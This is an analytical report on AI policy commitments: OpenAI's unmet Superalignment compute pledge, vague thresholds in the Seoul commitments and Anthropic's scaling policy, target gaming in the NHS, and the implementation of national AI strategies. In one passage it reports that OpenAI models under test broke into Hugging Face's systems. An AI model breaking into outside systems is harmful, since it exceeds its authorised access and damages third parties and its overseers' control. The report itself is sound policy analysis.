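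Governments sometimes offer this bargain openly. *Comparative institutional analysis for public health* quotes Andrew Lansley, the health secretary who launched the Responsibility Deal, as arguing that partnership would secure "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation". That could have been true if the pledges had matched what a law would have required, but the companies had a large say in what they pledged.

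The White House commitments of 2023 were explicitly a stopgap until regulation arrived. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that a year later the United States still had no binding rules to make companies follow through. Several people told Transformer that the commitments were a good first step because they were faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see possible rules in action. Congress might have failed to act even without the promises, so the lack of a law does not show that they prevented one. Voluntary promises can also help bring about regulation, and some AI commitments have since become law.

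### OpenAI's promise of computing power

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and this team was to work on systems much smarter than humans. OpenAI said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that over the next four years it would give this problem 20 percent of the computing power (or "compute") it had "secured to date". Leike wrote on Twitter that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

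OpenAI's 20 percent pledge was more concrete than most promises in AI, with a percentage, a starting point and a period. But it was smaller than it sounded, because it applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company was growing fast. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power then and 1,000 four years later (invented numbers), the pledge would amount to 2 percent of the later total. Many readers missed this. The South China Morning Post reported that the project would take up a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, so OpenAI got credit for a larger promise than it had made. OpenAI also benefited because the announcement served as a recruitment advertisement.

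Less than a year later, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that its computing budget had never come close to 20 percent of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The company set budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but according to these sources OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

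One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, or 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year at first and the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI could give the work very little until 2026 and still keep its promise.

The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, so the public has no figures to check. But the sources agreed on the main point, and Leike's statement under his own name supports them. The sources disagreed about the cause. Five said access to computing power worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman returned within days. Another said the problem had existed from the beginning. If the five are right, the promise depended partly on one senior person's influence inside the company, which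 is left out when the company is modelled as a single decision-maker.

This case also shows how an organisation can affect *p*. Only insiders knew how much computing power the team received. Kahn reported that departing employees had to sign agreements under which OpenAI could take back equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause and that he had not known about it. The company began to change its paperwork. Whatever its purpose, such a clause makes the public less likely to hear of a broken promise.

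In a July 2024 letter, five senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Their question left out the commitment's words "secured to date". OpenAI replied that it would uphold the promise, and Altman wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20 percent to "safety efforts across the entire company" (NDTV, 2024). The company did not say how much computing power it had used so far.

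OpenAI had some basis for saying that the pledge was never for one team, because it wrote in the 2023 announcement that it expected "many teams to contribute". But it promised the computing power for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", which is much narrower than safety. It also described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. If that existing work counts towards the 20 percent, the company can meet much of its promise with things it would have done anyway, so the new wording lowers *C* in the model.

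The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI has not technically missed the target. But Kahn's sources said the company had failed to supply the team it had presented as its main bet on the problem. Unless OpenAI publishes how much computing power it has used and for what, outsiders will not be able to judge the final result either.

OpenAI has since shown that it will accept substantial costs for safety. In August 2026 it stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, a figure unrelated to the 2023 pledge. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites two recent developments: models under test had broken into the systems of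 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, and an unreleased model might have reached OpenAI's critical threshold for cyberattack ability. The danger was immediate and could have caused losses whether or not anyone noticed a broken promise. The monitoring could count towards the pledge as Altman restated it in 2024, but probably not under the 2023 wording, because it protects against models that OpenAI is building now.

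## How vague wording makes a miss hard to establish

OpenAI's promise of computing power specified a percentage and a time period, but according to one insider, nobody told the team how to calculate its share. Most AI commitments are even less specific. Vague wording lowers *p*, the chance that people notice a miss, even when all the facts are public. If a promise doesn't define what counts as a miss, even an auditor with access to every company record can't establish one.

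### Where the vagueness sits

A promise can be vague in its verb, scope, measure, threshold, deadline or escape clause. The examples below come from three documents. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the 2024 Seoul commitments with their footnotes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. The deadline example comes from a pledge that governments made at the end of the Seoul summit, which the UK government announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

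| Vague part | Who promised | Wording | Dispute it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | Anthropic | "work toward a practice of seeking comprehensive, public external review" | Whether a year of private trials with reviewers, and no published review, keeps the promise |
| Scope | Seoul signatories | Models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" | Whether the promises cover a model slightly weaker than the best rival's, or one that leads only in coding |
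| Measure | Anthropic | "a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" | How much evidence makes an argument strong, and who judges it |
| Threshold | Anthropic | AI that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | How much help is significant, and compared with what: a textbook, a search engine or last year's models |
| Deadline | Governments at Seoul | "over the coming months" | Whether proposals that appear after 18 months are late |
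| Escape clause | Anthropic | "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape" | Whether a successful attack on the safeguards breaks the promise or is the kind of event the clause excuses |

An escape clause can be as short as "as appropriate", which occurs four times in the eight numbered paragraphs of the Seoul commitments. Under them, for instance, companies should assess a model's risks before and during training "as appropriate", so a company that never did so could reply that it had not been appropriate. Outsiders can set more specific criteria, as researchers did with a scoring rubric for the White House commitments, but a company can then object that it never promised to meet them.

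### Experiments on specific goals

People may also put less effort into carrying out vague promises. In a typical goal-setting experiment, researchers give two groups the same task. They ask one group to reach a specific, difficult target, such as 20 correct sums in five minutes, and tell the other to "do your best".

*A Meta-Analytic Study of the Effects of Goal Setting on Task Performance* (Mento, Steel and Karren, 1987) combined 49 studies with 5,844 participants. The studies compared specific, difficult goals with general goals, "do your best" goals or no goal. People with specific, difficult goals performed better by 0.44 standard deviations on average, so a typical person with such a goal did better than about 67 percent of the comparison group. The effect was larger in laboratories (0.57) than in workplaces and other field settings (0.35).

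*Unique Effects of Goal Setting on Behavior Change*, a meta-analysis by Epton and colleagues, is a stricter test because it includes only randomised trials and covers unpublished theses. Across 384 comparisons with 16,523 participants, setting a goal improved results by 0.34 standard deviations. In about two-thirds of the comparisons, the control group had been told to do its best. The effect was 0.45 for difficult goals and 0.25 for both easy and moderate ones.

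These results favour specific wording, but they are weak evidence about companies. In Epton and colleagues' data, two-thirds of the comparisons used university students and about half involved mental tasks such as mazes. On average, the researchers measured the result two weeks after setting the goal. Small studies with large effects also seemed overrepresented, although the effect was still 0.38 in the larger studies alone.

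The goals compared with "do your best" were harder as well as more specific, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of specificity. In most of the comparisons, someone other than the participant also set the goal. But a company writes its own promises and can choose specific but easy ones, for which the experiments found a smaller benefit.

Epton and colleagues found that goals had about twice as much effect on the thing they named (0.37) as on something indirectly related to it (0.18), such as a person's weight when the goal was to resist unhealthy food. If organisations behave similarly, precise targets have a drawback, because a company that promises a test result will improve that result more than the safety the test is meant to measure.

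### Capability thresholds and the "zone of ambiguity"

Capability thresholds are especially hard to make precise because they concern what people could do with a model in the real world, which a company has to infer from tests. When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, it wrote that preset thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

Its main example was biological weapons. Tests that a company can run quickly and easily mostly measure knowledge. They can show that a model poses little risk, since a model that fails basic biology questions is unlikely to help anyone make a weapon. But they can't show that a model is dangerous, because making a weapon takes more than knowledge. Anthropic reported that its models now passed most of these tests, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but it couldn't make one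 that the risk was high either.

Anthropic looked for better evidence by supporting a large wet-lab trial, in which people do practical laboratory work. The results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models become available before such studies finish. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, put the interval between model releases at two months. At that rate, three newer models would be out by the end of a six-month trial.

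A slow trial can still confirm that a company's models have crossed a threshold. If it finds that the old model helped people substantially, newer models can probably help at least as much. But if the trial finds no such help, that rarely shows that the company's latest model is still below the threshold.

Anthropic called this situation a "zone of ambiguity". It applied the stricter safeguards anyway, starting in May 2025, but found that its own uncertainty weakened its case for other companies and governments to do the same. If a company's own experts can't tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, an outsider can't prove that the company broke its promise by ignoring it.

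Putting numbers in a threshold doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Anthropic's models cross its threshold for automated AI research if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. In the company's example of doubling, a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, so a year at double speed would bring two years' growth, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

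Even this left unclear whether AI tools would cross the threshold by offsetting a slowdown. Suppose that AI progress would have slowed to half its usual speed, but AI tools doubled that speed, so the overall pace stayed the same. The tools would have had a huge effect without any visible acceleration. In July 2026 Anthropic reworded the threshold to make clear that such a case would not cross it, since the aim was to detect progress that feeds on itself and keeps speeding up. The company had already reworded the threshold in April, and it acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

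Rewording can also make a threshold stricter. According to Mowshowitz, version 3.0's threshold covered new biological and chemical weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In the July version, Anthropic lowered this to consequences "comparable to or worse than" those of COVID-19, so a less destructive weapon now counts.

### Convenience or scientific uncertainty

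Vague wording about capabilities can be honest, but a company can also blame the science for vagueness that suits it. One test is whether the company could have been specific without any new science. Nobody can reliably measure whether a model would "significantly help" someone make a weapon, but Anthropic could set a date now for its first full external review. It says that no established organisations or procedures exist for such reviews and that it is treating them as an experiment, which is a good reason to choose a distant date but a weak reason to give no date at all. Other parts of its policy are precise, requiring it to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to share the full text with at least 200 employees.

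From October 2024, Anthropic required a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold, so inconclusive results counted in favour of stronger safeguards. A company that wanted vagueness only for its own convenience would have had little reason to adopt that rule. Under the July 2026 wording, by contrast, Anthropic considers the threshold for automated research met only "if we determine" that one of the two conditions holds, so unresolved doubt about the speed of progress would seem to leave the threshold unmet.

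Mowshowitz wrote of version 3.0, in which Anthropic also withdrew its pause commitment, that "precise language becomes vague language, throughout." Earlier versions had tied levels of capability to specific sets of safeguards. Mowshowitz thought those versions were meant to force the company either to do what it had agreed or to admit that it hadn't. He argued that a company that only has to convince itself can always find an argument to do so when enough is at stake.

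Anthropic gives a different explanation. It found that listing specific controls for future models was "overly rigid", and it can't yet say in detail which tests or safeguards those models will need. It also acknowledges that companies may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment, and recommends that third parties eventually judge whether companies' arguments are adequate.

The state of the science is a good reason not to fix the list of tests years in advance, but it doesn't justify letting the company judge its own argument. Mowshowitz's criticism is stronger on that point.

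### How precise targets invite gaming

Precise targets have drawbacks too, as England's National Health Service (NHS) found in the early 2000s. From 2001 the government gave NHS organisations an annual rating of zero to three stars, based on about 50 kinds of target. Managers of organisations with poor ratings risked public shaming and dismissal. Bevan and Hood (2006) examined the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters*.

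Reported performance improved. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in the spring of 2004. Ambulance services were supposed to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Before the star ratings, some managed only 40 percent, but by the end of the first year in which this was a key target, even the worst managed nearly 70 percent. By March 2003, according to official figures, almost nobody in England was waiting more than a year for planned hospital treatment. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which did not use star ratings, 10, 16 and 22 percent of patients on waiting lists had waited that long.

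But Bevan and Hood also found a good deal of gaming. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them below eight minutes. Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Hospitals had 12 hours to find a bed for an emergency patient after deciding to admit them, and some met this target by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. One major hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

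Nobody knows how much of the improvement was real, because nobody systematically audited the figures. Patient surveys suggest that some of it was. The share of patients who reported spending less than four hours in emergency departments rose from 69 percent in 2002–03 to 77 percent in 2004–05, but the official figure for 2004–05 was 96 percent.

Gaming a target requires a motive as well as an opportunity. All four countries of the United Kingdom had the same eight-minute ambulance target, but *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) found that only England met it. England was also the only country where missing the target damaged a service's reputation. That pressure led to both real improvement and manipulation, while precise wording achieved little without it. AI companies currently face little pressure to keep their voluntary commitments,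 so they have little reason to game them. They would have more reason if governments or customers began to penalize misses.

A precise rule can distort work even when everyone is honest. When Anthropic lengthened the interval between its model evaluations in 2024, it said the three-month deadline had forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more thorough testing and better methods. In the same revision, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, partly because predefined tests could miss new risks. A fixed test would also be easy to exploit. A company that had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored 80 percent on a named biology test could adjust training until the model scored 79.

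### When a looser standard works better

Bevan and Hood proposed making targets harder to game rather than abandoning them. This could be done by using general standards or by leaving organisations unsure when and how they would be checked, just as drivers may know where speed cameras are but not which ones are switched on. Bevan and Hood also wanted auditors to check the underlying data and inspectors to visit in person, because staff often tell visitors things that never appear in the figures. In American and Australian nursing homes, inspectors rarely finish a visit without a useful tip from an employee.

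In *Beyond Targets* (2020), Hamblin and Shuker suggest that patients, local hospitals and central agencies should agree on how to pursue broad national goals and then track progress together. They were responding to *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (2019), in which Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues studied how hospitals gamed a target for dealing with 95 percent of emergency patients within six hours. Their proposal depends on a good deal of trust, which is harder to justify when an AI company profits from releasing a model sooner.

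A looser standard is better when the available tests cover only a small part of what matters and the organisation can adjust its behaviour to fit them. Such a standard also needs a competent outside reviewer who can see the evidence and publish a verdict. A promise to publish a document gains nothing from a looser standard, because a date is easy to check and hard to manipulate. Biological thresholds are much better suited to one, because quick tests can no longer establish whether a model has crossed them.

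AI companies have mostly adopted loose standards without an outside reviewer to judge whether they meet them. Anthropic must obtain an external review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", or if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for one. Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable, and its leaders or the trust decide whether the redactions are significant. An outsider would have to dispute both judgements to show that the company had wrongly skipped a review.

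A promise can also combine the two approaches by leaving the content of a risk assessment to expert judgement but specifying who decides, by what date, and what happens if the answer is unclear.

### Rewriting a Seoul promise

The Seoul signatories promised to set risk thresholds and to "assess whether these thresholds have been breached", including by monitoring how close a model is to a breach. According to a footnote in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, it "should be possible" to make this assessment. But the promise doesn't specify when a company must do it, whether it has to publish the result for each model, or what follows from an unclear result. If a company tested its models once a year and published only a general summary, it could claim to have kept the promise, and a critic could reasonably disagree. Here is a version that leaves less room for argument:

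> A company will publish a report on or before the day it first offers the public a model with a new name or version number. The report will mark each threshold in the company's published safety framework as "crossed", "not crossed" or "unclear" for that model, and give the name and result of at least one test for each threshold. The company will treat "unclear" as "crossed" when it decides which safeguards to apply.

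Two strangers could check whether a company had published the required report by comparing the release date, the safety framework and the report itself. Both would conclude that the company had missed the target if the model came out on Tuesday and the report on Friday, or if the framework had five thresholds and the report covered only four. They might still disagree about whether the tests were any good, which is a question for an outside reviewer.

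The new wording gives the company less flexibility. The company could not release an urgent security fix under a new version number until the report was ready. It would have to publish test results that might help competitors or people looking for a dangerous model, whereas the original commitments let it withhold such information. It would also have to pay for stronger safeguards on models that might turn out to be harmless. Anthropic found this cost reasonable for its current safeguards, but warned that it might not be for the much stronger ones that future models could need.

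The public would also lose something, because the rewritten promise does not cover models that a company uses only internally. It leaves them out because outsiders can't see when that use begins. A company could also avoid the report by updating a model without changing its name or number. Requiring a report whenever the model's weights change would close that loophole, but only insiders would know when they had changed, and even a trivial adjustment would require a new report.

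Sixteen organisations agreed to the original wording. Fewer would probably have agreed to this version, because the promise would be harder to keep and people would be more likely to notice a miss.

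## Unrealistic plans and missing resources in national AI strategies

A precisely worded target can fail even if the people who set it intend to meet it. They may have misjudged how long the work would take, or never arranged for anyone to do it. In the model of *A*, *C*, *p* and *L*, they expected a low *C* and found a high one. National AI strategies are good evidence about such failures because they contain long lists of tasks, and outsiders have counted how many the responsible agencies completed.

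### The planning fallacy

British Columbia agreed to join Canada in 1871 on condition that a railway would reach its coast by 1881, but the builders didn't finish it until 1885. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) use this and other late projects in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* to introduce the planning fallacy, which is people's belief that their own project will go as planned even though they know that most similar projects have run late. They then looked for the same error in university students.

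In the first study, researchers telephoned 37 students who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked each for three forecasts of how long they would take. The students took 55.5 days on average, longer than all three forecasts.

| What the student was asked to assume | Average forecast | Students who finished in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
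| Nothing (best estimate) | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as badly as possible | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The averages leave out four students who still hadn't submitted a thesis two semesters later, so the typical delay was worse than the table suggests. Still, students who expected to take longer usually did, with a correlation of 0.77 between forecast and result.

To find out where the optimism came from, the researchers asked other students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. On average, 71 percent of their thoughts were about how the work would go, 3 percent were about possible problems, and 7 percent were about past experience. Most students could remember an earlier project that had run late, but they blamed the delay on more temporary and specific causes than they did when a friend was late. A ministry can likewise blame its last overrun on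 a temporary cause, such as an election.

A further experiment tested whether people can correct the error. The researchers gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. One group only predicted when they would finish, and expected to take 5.5 days but took 6.8. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work, which barely helped (5.3 days predicted, 6.3 taken). A third group also worked out when they would finish this tutorial if they followed that pattern, and described how that might happen. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0.

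So remembering past delays did little good until the students applied them to the task in front of them. Even then, the third group's forecasts were off by about two days on average, like the others', but its errors were split evenly between overestimates and underestimates. That would help a government with a hundred tasks, because the total would come out about right, but the government still wouldn't know which tasks were going to be late.

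Students met deadlines set by someone else much more often than they met their own forecasts. In another of the studies, 62 students had an outside deadline for academic work. On average, the work was due in 12.9 days, and the students expected to finish in 5.9 days but took 11.0. The deadline was met by 81 percent of them, but only 39 percent met their own forecast. The tutorial experiment confirms that deadlines cause people to finish sooner, since the researchers assigned the deadlines at random. Students given one week finished after 4.3 days on average, and students given two weeks finished after 9.1.

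These were small tasks, and a student who misses a deadline loses marks. But the contrast matters for announced targets, because a date that a government sets for itself and can move without anyone's permission is more like a student's forecast than a teacher's deadline.

### Forecasting from the record of similar projects

Large projects have an even worse record than student essays. Bent Flyvbjerg has collected data on more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries, from Olympic Games to nuclear power plants. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, 91.5 percent of them went over budget, over schedule or both. Thought Economics' *Only 8.5% of projects meet or exceed their time and budget* quotes Flyvbjerg as saying that only 0.5 percent of all projects met both targets and also delivered the benefits their sponsors had promised.

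The 91.5 percent figure counts a project that was a week late the same as one that cost five times its budget, so it is a poor guide to the size of a typical overrun. It also doesn't distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate ones. Buehler and colleagues note that sponsors of public works may offer optimistic figures on purpose to win political approval.

*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes a remedy for sincere planners called reference class forecasting, which the American Planning Association endorsed in 2005. Planners take an "outside view" and start from how similar projects turned out, instead of adding up the steps in their own plan.

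Suppose a ministry has a plan to open a public computing centre in 24 months. It finds 20 earlier projects whose sponsors had also planned on about two years. Half of them took more than 36 months, and 16 of the 20 finished within 48. If the ministry wants an 80 percent chance of meeting its date, it should announce 48 months, however convincing its own schedule looks. If it needs the centre sooner, it can build a smaller one. (The numbers are invented.)

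The method depends on choosing the right projects for comparison, and a ministry that likes its plan can choose only the ones that went well. New technology makes the choice harder, since few governments have built a national AI research facility. But many tasks in an AI strategy are ordinary government work, such as hiring specialists, issuing guidance, awarding grants and getting building permits, and governments have many years of records showing how long those take.

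### Two American attempts

Besides a realistic date, a government target needs a named agency, money, staff, a list of tasks with dates, and a public tracker of which tasks are finished. Researchers at Stanford University have followed American AI policy closely, and their work suggests how much some of these matter.

In December 2022, Lawrence, Cui and Ho published a study of how well the US government had implemented two executive orders, from 2019 and 2020, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. Together, these three measures from the first Trump administration formed the core of American AI strategy. The researchers searched more than 200 federal agencies for evidence that officials had carried out each requirement, and could verify fewer than 40 percent of the requirements. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI summarises the work on its page *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*,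 calling the findings "sobering" and the implementation "weak and inconsistent".

These requirements were legally binding, unlike voluntary commitments. When a government doesn't carry out its own binding orders, looser promises may also go unfulfilled.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 went much better. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) counted 150 requirements and found that more than 50 federal bodies had the main responsibility for them. The order set deadlines for 72 percent of the requirements, and 94 percent of those deadlines fell within a year. Stanford published a tracker with a line for each requirement, and the White House issued progress reports.

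Ninety days after the AI executive order, the White House reported that agencies had completed all 21 requirements then due. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) counted a requirement as implemented only if there was public evidence apart from the White House's report. It confirmed 11 of the 21, judged eight to be in progress and found no conclusive evidence for the other two. One unconfirmed claim was that the Department of Transportation had set up an AI working group, which no public source described in any detail.

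At 180 days, the White House said it had met 69 requirements, and Stanford could confirm 49 of them, or 71 percent. The 69 appear to be every requirement due by then rather than a favourable selection, since Stanford had counted 21 deadlines in the first 90 days and 48 in the next 90.

At the end of the order's first year, the White House said agencies had completed more than one hundred actions, each on schedule (Axios, *AI executive order hits 1 year mark*, 2024). Nobody outside the government checked that claim action by action. Stanford HAI last updated the tracker's record of progress in June 2024 and stopped work on it after President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

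### Deadlines, tracking or easier tasks

Three explanations for the improvement are plausible: the 2023 order had more deadlines, more people were watching, or its tasks were easier.

Deadlines probably helped. Stanford HAI reported that, in the earlier orders, agencies had verifiably carried out a considerably higher share of the requirements with deadlines than of those without. But people who write orders tend to set deadlines for tasks with a clear end, such as publishing a report, and not for instructions to "prioritize" funding or "streamline" a process, which would be harder to finish and verify regardless of the deadline. The student experiment is better evidence that deadlines matter, at least for small tasks, because the researchers assigned different deadlines for the same task.

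Tracking also seems to have mattered. After the 2022 study, Congress held hearings and asked agencies for regular updates, and Stanford began to see more agencies meeting their requirements. The researchers think the Biden administration learned from this when it wrote the 2023 order with clearer tasks, owners, timelines and reporting rules. This claim calls for some caution because they are describing the influence of their own work. Better reporting also raises the verified share even if agencies do no more work. Officials may have completed but not reported some of the 60-odd percent of requirements that the 2022 study could not verify.

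The best way to test whether the tasks were simply easier is to compare results on a task that hardly changed. The 2019 order required agencies to publish plans for AI, and so did a 2024 memo from the White House budget office that followed from Biden's order. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) found that 12 percent of the agencies covered had published plans under the 2019 order, compared with 86 percent under the memo.

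However, the 12 and 86 percent figures cover different agencies. The 86 percent figure covers only 35 large ones. All 24 major departments and agencies published, as did six of the 11 large independent agencies. The figure also counts agencies that only declared in writing that they did not use AI. Of all 266 agencies that Stanford examined, 55 (21 percent) had published a plan or a declaration. That is still higher than 12 percent, even though some of the 266 may not have been required to publish anything. Easier tasks therefore can't explain the whole improvement, but the true gain was probably much smaller than the jump from 12 to 86 percent.

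Of the 35 large agencies, 22 (63 percent) published on time, and eight more published within several weeks of the deadline. Interest in AI also grew enormously between 2019 and 2024, which would have pushed officials to act under almost any order. The evidence better supports a combination of dates, named owners and public attention than any one of them alone, but it can't show how much each contributed.

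### Money and staff

The 2023 order was weaker on resources. Stanford found that 65 percent of agencies had not specifically requested money for AI in their 2025 budget proposals, though uncertainty about the budget may have discouraged some. Agencies that did ask requested an average of $270,000 for the office of their chief AI officer, whom each agency had to appoint to lead this work. The Defense Department was an exception, proposing $435 million for its equivalent office.

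Of the 80 new chief AI officers whom agencies had publicly named, 89 percent had received the title on top of an existing post, such as chief information officer. Such officers already know the agency and have authority over its computers, but they may have only a few hours a week for the target they are responsible for. The obstacles to responsible AI use that agencies listed most often in their plans were a lack of resources, expertise and technical infrastructure.

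The plans suggest that agencies with little capacity beyond writing documents are more likely to draft guidance than to set up safeguards. Of 42 agencies that filed plans, 25 said they were developing staff guidance on generative AI. Only 14 said they had set up safeguards and oversight for it, and nine explained how those safeguards worked.

### Europe's spending and adoption targets

The European Union has set targets for AI investment but controls only part of that investment. The European Court of Auditors (2024) lists a target of €20 billion in public and private investment over 2018–2020, then €20 billion a year over the following decade. The European Commission planned to raise the EU's own AI funding to €1.5 billion in 2018–2020 and €1 billion a year in 2021–2027, about 5 percent of the yearly target. The rest depends on companies and national governments, four of which still had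 no AI strategy when the auditors reported.

Even the part that the Commission controlled fell short. According to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024), auditors found that the EU had spent €600 million too little on AI because Horizon Europe, its main research programme, was late to start in 2021. The shortfall equals more than half of a year's planned funding. This could happen without anyone changing their mind about AI, because the money was supposed to flow through a programme that wasn't running yet. Planners who had looked at when earlier EU programmes started might have allowed for the delay.

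The auditors also criticised the Commission for lacking performance indicators, checks on projects after they had ended, and an accurate overview of which AI projects the EU was funding. A spending target makes such gaps easy to overlook, because the EU can meet it without learning whether the money achieved anything. The auditors recommended that the Commission reassess the investment targets (Pingen, 2024, *European Court of Auditors' Special Report on EU Efforts*).

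The 2022 decision that put the EU's "Digital Decade" targets into law calls for 75 percent of firms to use at least one of cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030. A company that stores its files in the cloud but does not use AI would count. The Court of Auditors, however, describes the target as 75 percent of firms using AI.

The Commission published its latest progress report in June 2026. According to a summary of the report by CADE (2026), a civil society project on digital policy, 46.7 percent of firms use cloud computing, 39.9 percent use data analytics and nearly 20 percent use AI. Data analytics is a broader category than the "big data" in the target, so more firms qualify.

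If every firm that uses AI or data analytics also uses the cloud, 46.7 percent of firms meet the legal definition. If the groups hardly overlap, almost all firms do, since the three shares add up to more than 100 percent. The true share must be between these two, probably nearer the lower one because firms that adopt one of these technologies are more likely to adopt another. On the auditors' reading, the EU is at 20 percent, 55 points short of the target.

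AI use rose by 48 percent in 2025, from roughly 13.5 percent of firms to nearly 20 percent. Reaching 75 percent by 2030 would take growth of about 30 percent a year, well below the 2025 rate. But it would also take a gain of 11 percentage points a year, and the gain in 2025 was only about 6.5. The percentage-point comparison is the safer guide to the last few years of the decade, because rapid percentage growth is easier from a low base and the last firms to adopt a technology usually have the least use for it. Still, AI tools have become so cheap and common that a forecast based on older business software could easily be too low.

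In its press release *2026 State of the Digital Decade report shows progress* (2026), the European Commission wrote that the challenge was now "delivering results at scale, speed and consistency". Neither version of the adoption target measures results in that sense, because a firm that tried a chatbot for customer complaints counts the same as a firm that rebuilt its factory around AI.

### Britain and China

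The British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 makes 50 recommendations. One of the most measurable is to expand the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers, at least twentyfold by 2030. This target needs a published starting level, because the government could otherwise count supercomputers that were already under construction as part of the growth. The target also covers only computing capacity. Researchers could still wait months for time on the machines if the government bought the hardware but did not fund the staff to run it.

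In 2017, China's State Council published an AI plan with goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. By 2020 the country was to keep pace with the world's most advanced AI and have a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2030 it was to lead the world, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The 2030 goal is the famous one, and The Brussels Times' *EU is lagging behind US and China in investments in artificial intelligence* summarises it as a plan to become the global AI leader.

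Leadership is hard to measure because a country can be ahead in patents or factory robots and behind in the most capable models. The industry figures are less firm than they look because they depend on which companies belong to the "core". If statisticians start counting a chip maker's whole revenue instead of only its revenue from AI chips, the industry's measured size grows even if no company sells more. To judge the goals fairly, they would have to use the same definition in 2020 and 2030, and revise the earlier figure whenever the definition changed.

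### The 2025 American plan

The Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025, six months after it rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. Stanford HAI's *Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan* (2025) counted 103 recommended actions. About a third had no lead agency, none had a timeline, and it was unclear whether new money would be available. The plan is also advisory, whereas Biden's order bound agencies.

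*America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, covers progress up to 27 August 2026. By then, the administration had completed a public output for seven of the plan's recommendations and partly carried out 54. Work was in progress on nine, and the other 33 could not be judged from the public record.

| | Orders and law of 2019–2020 | Executive order of 2023 | AI Action Plan of 2025 |
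|---|---|---|---|
| Binding on agencies | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deadlines | For some tasks | For 72% of tasks | None |
| Outside check | Stanford, 2022 | Stanford, after 180 days | Wilson Center, after 13 months |
| Verified as complete | Fewer than 40% | 71% of the tasks then due | 7%, with another 52% partly done |

The last and middle columns of this table are not fairly comparable, so the table does not prove that deadlines work. The Wilson Center used different standards from Stanford's, and because the plan has no deadlines, the center had to score all 103 recommendations, including ones that nobody could finish in a year. Many of them also require much harder work than Biden's order did in its first six months, such as providing new electricity supplies. About a third of the recommendations are unverifiable and about a third have no lead agency, but nobody has shown that these are the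 same recommendations.

The Wilson Center found that agencies made more progress on recommendations they could satisfy by issuing a document or setting up a programme than on those that needed construction, money from Congress, or agreement with companies and other governments. For example, agencies had selected federal sites for data centres, but the audit found no completed data centres or delivered power that it could attribute to the plan. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications for a programme to export American AI but had not publicly named any package for priority support. These projects may still succeed, since one year is a short time to build anything large.

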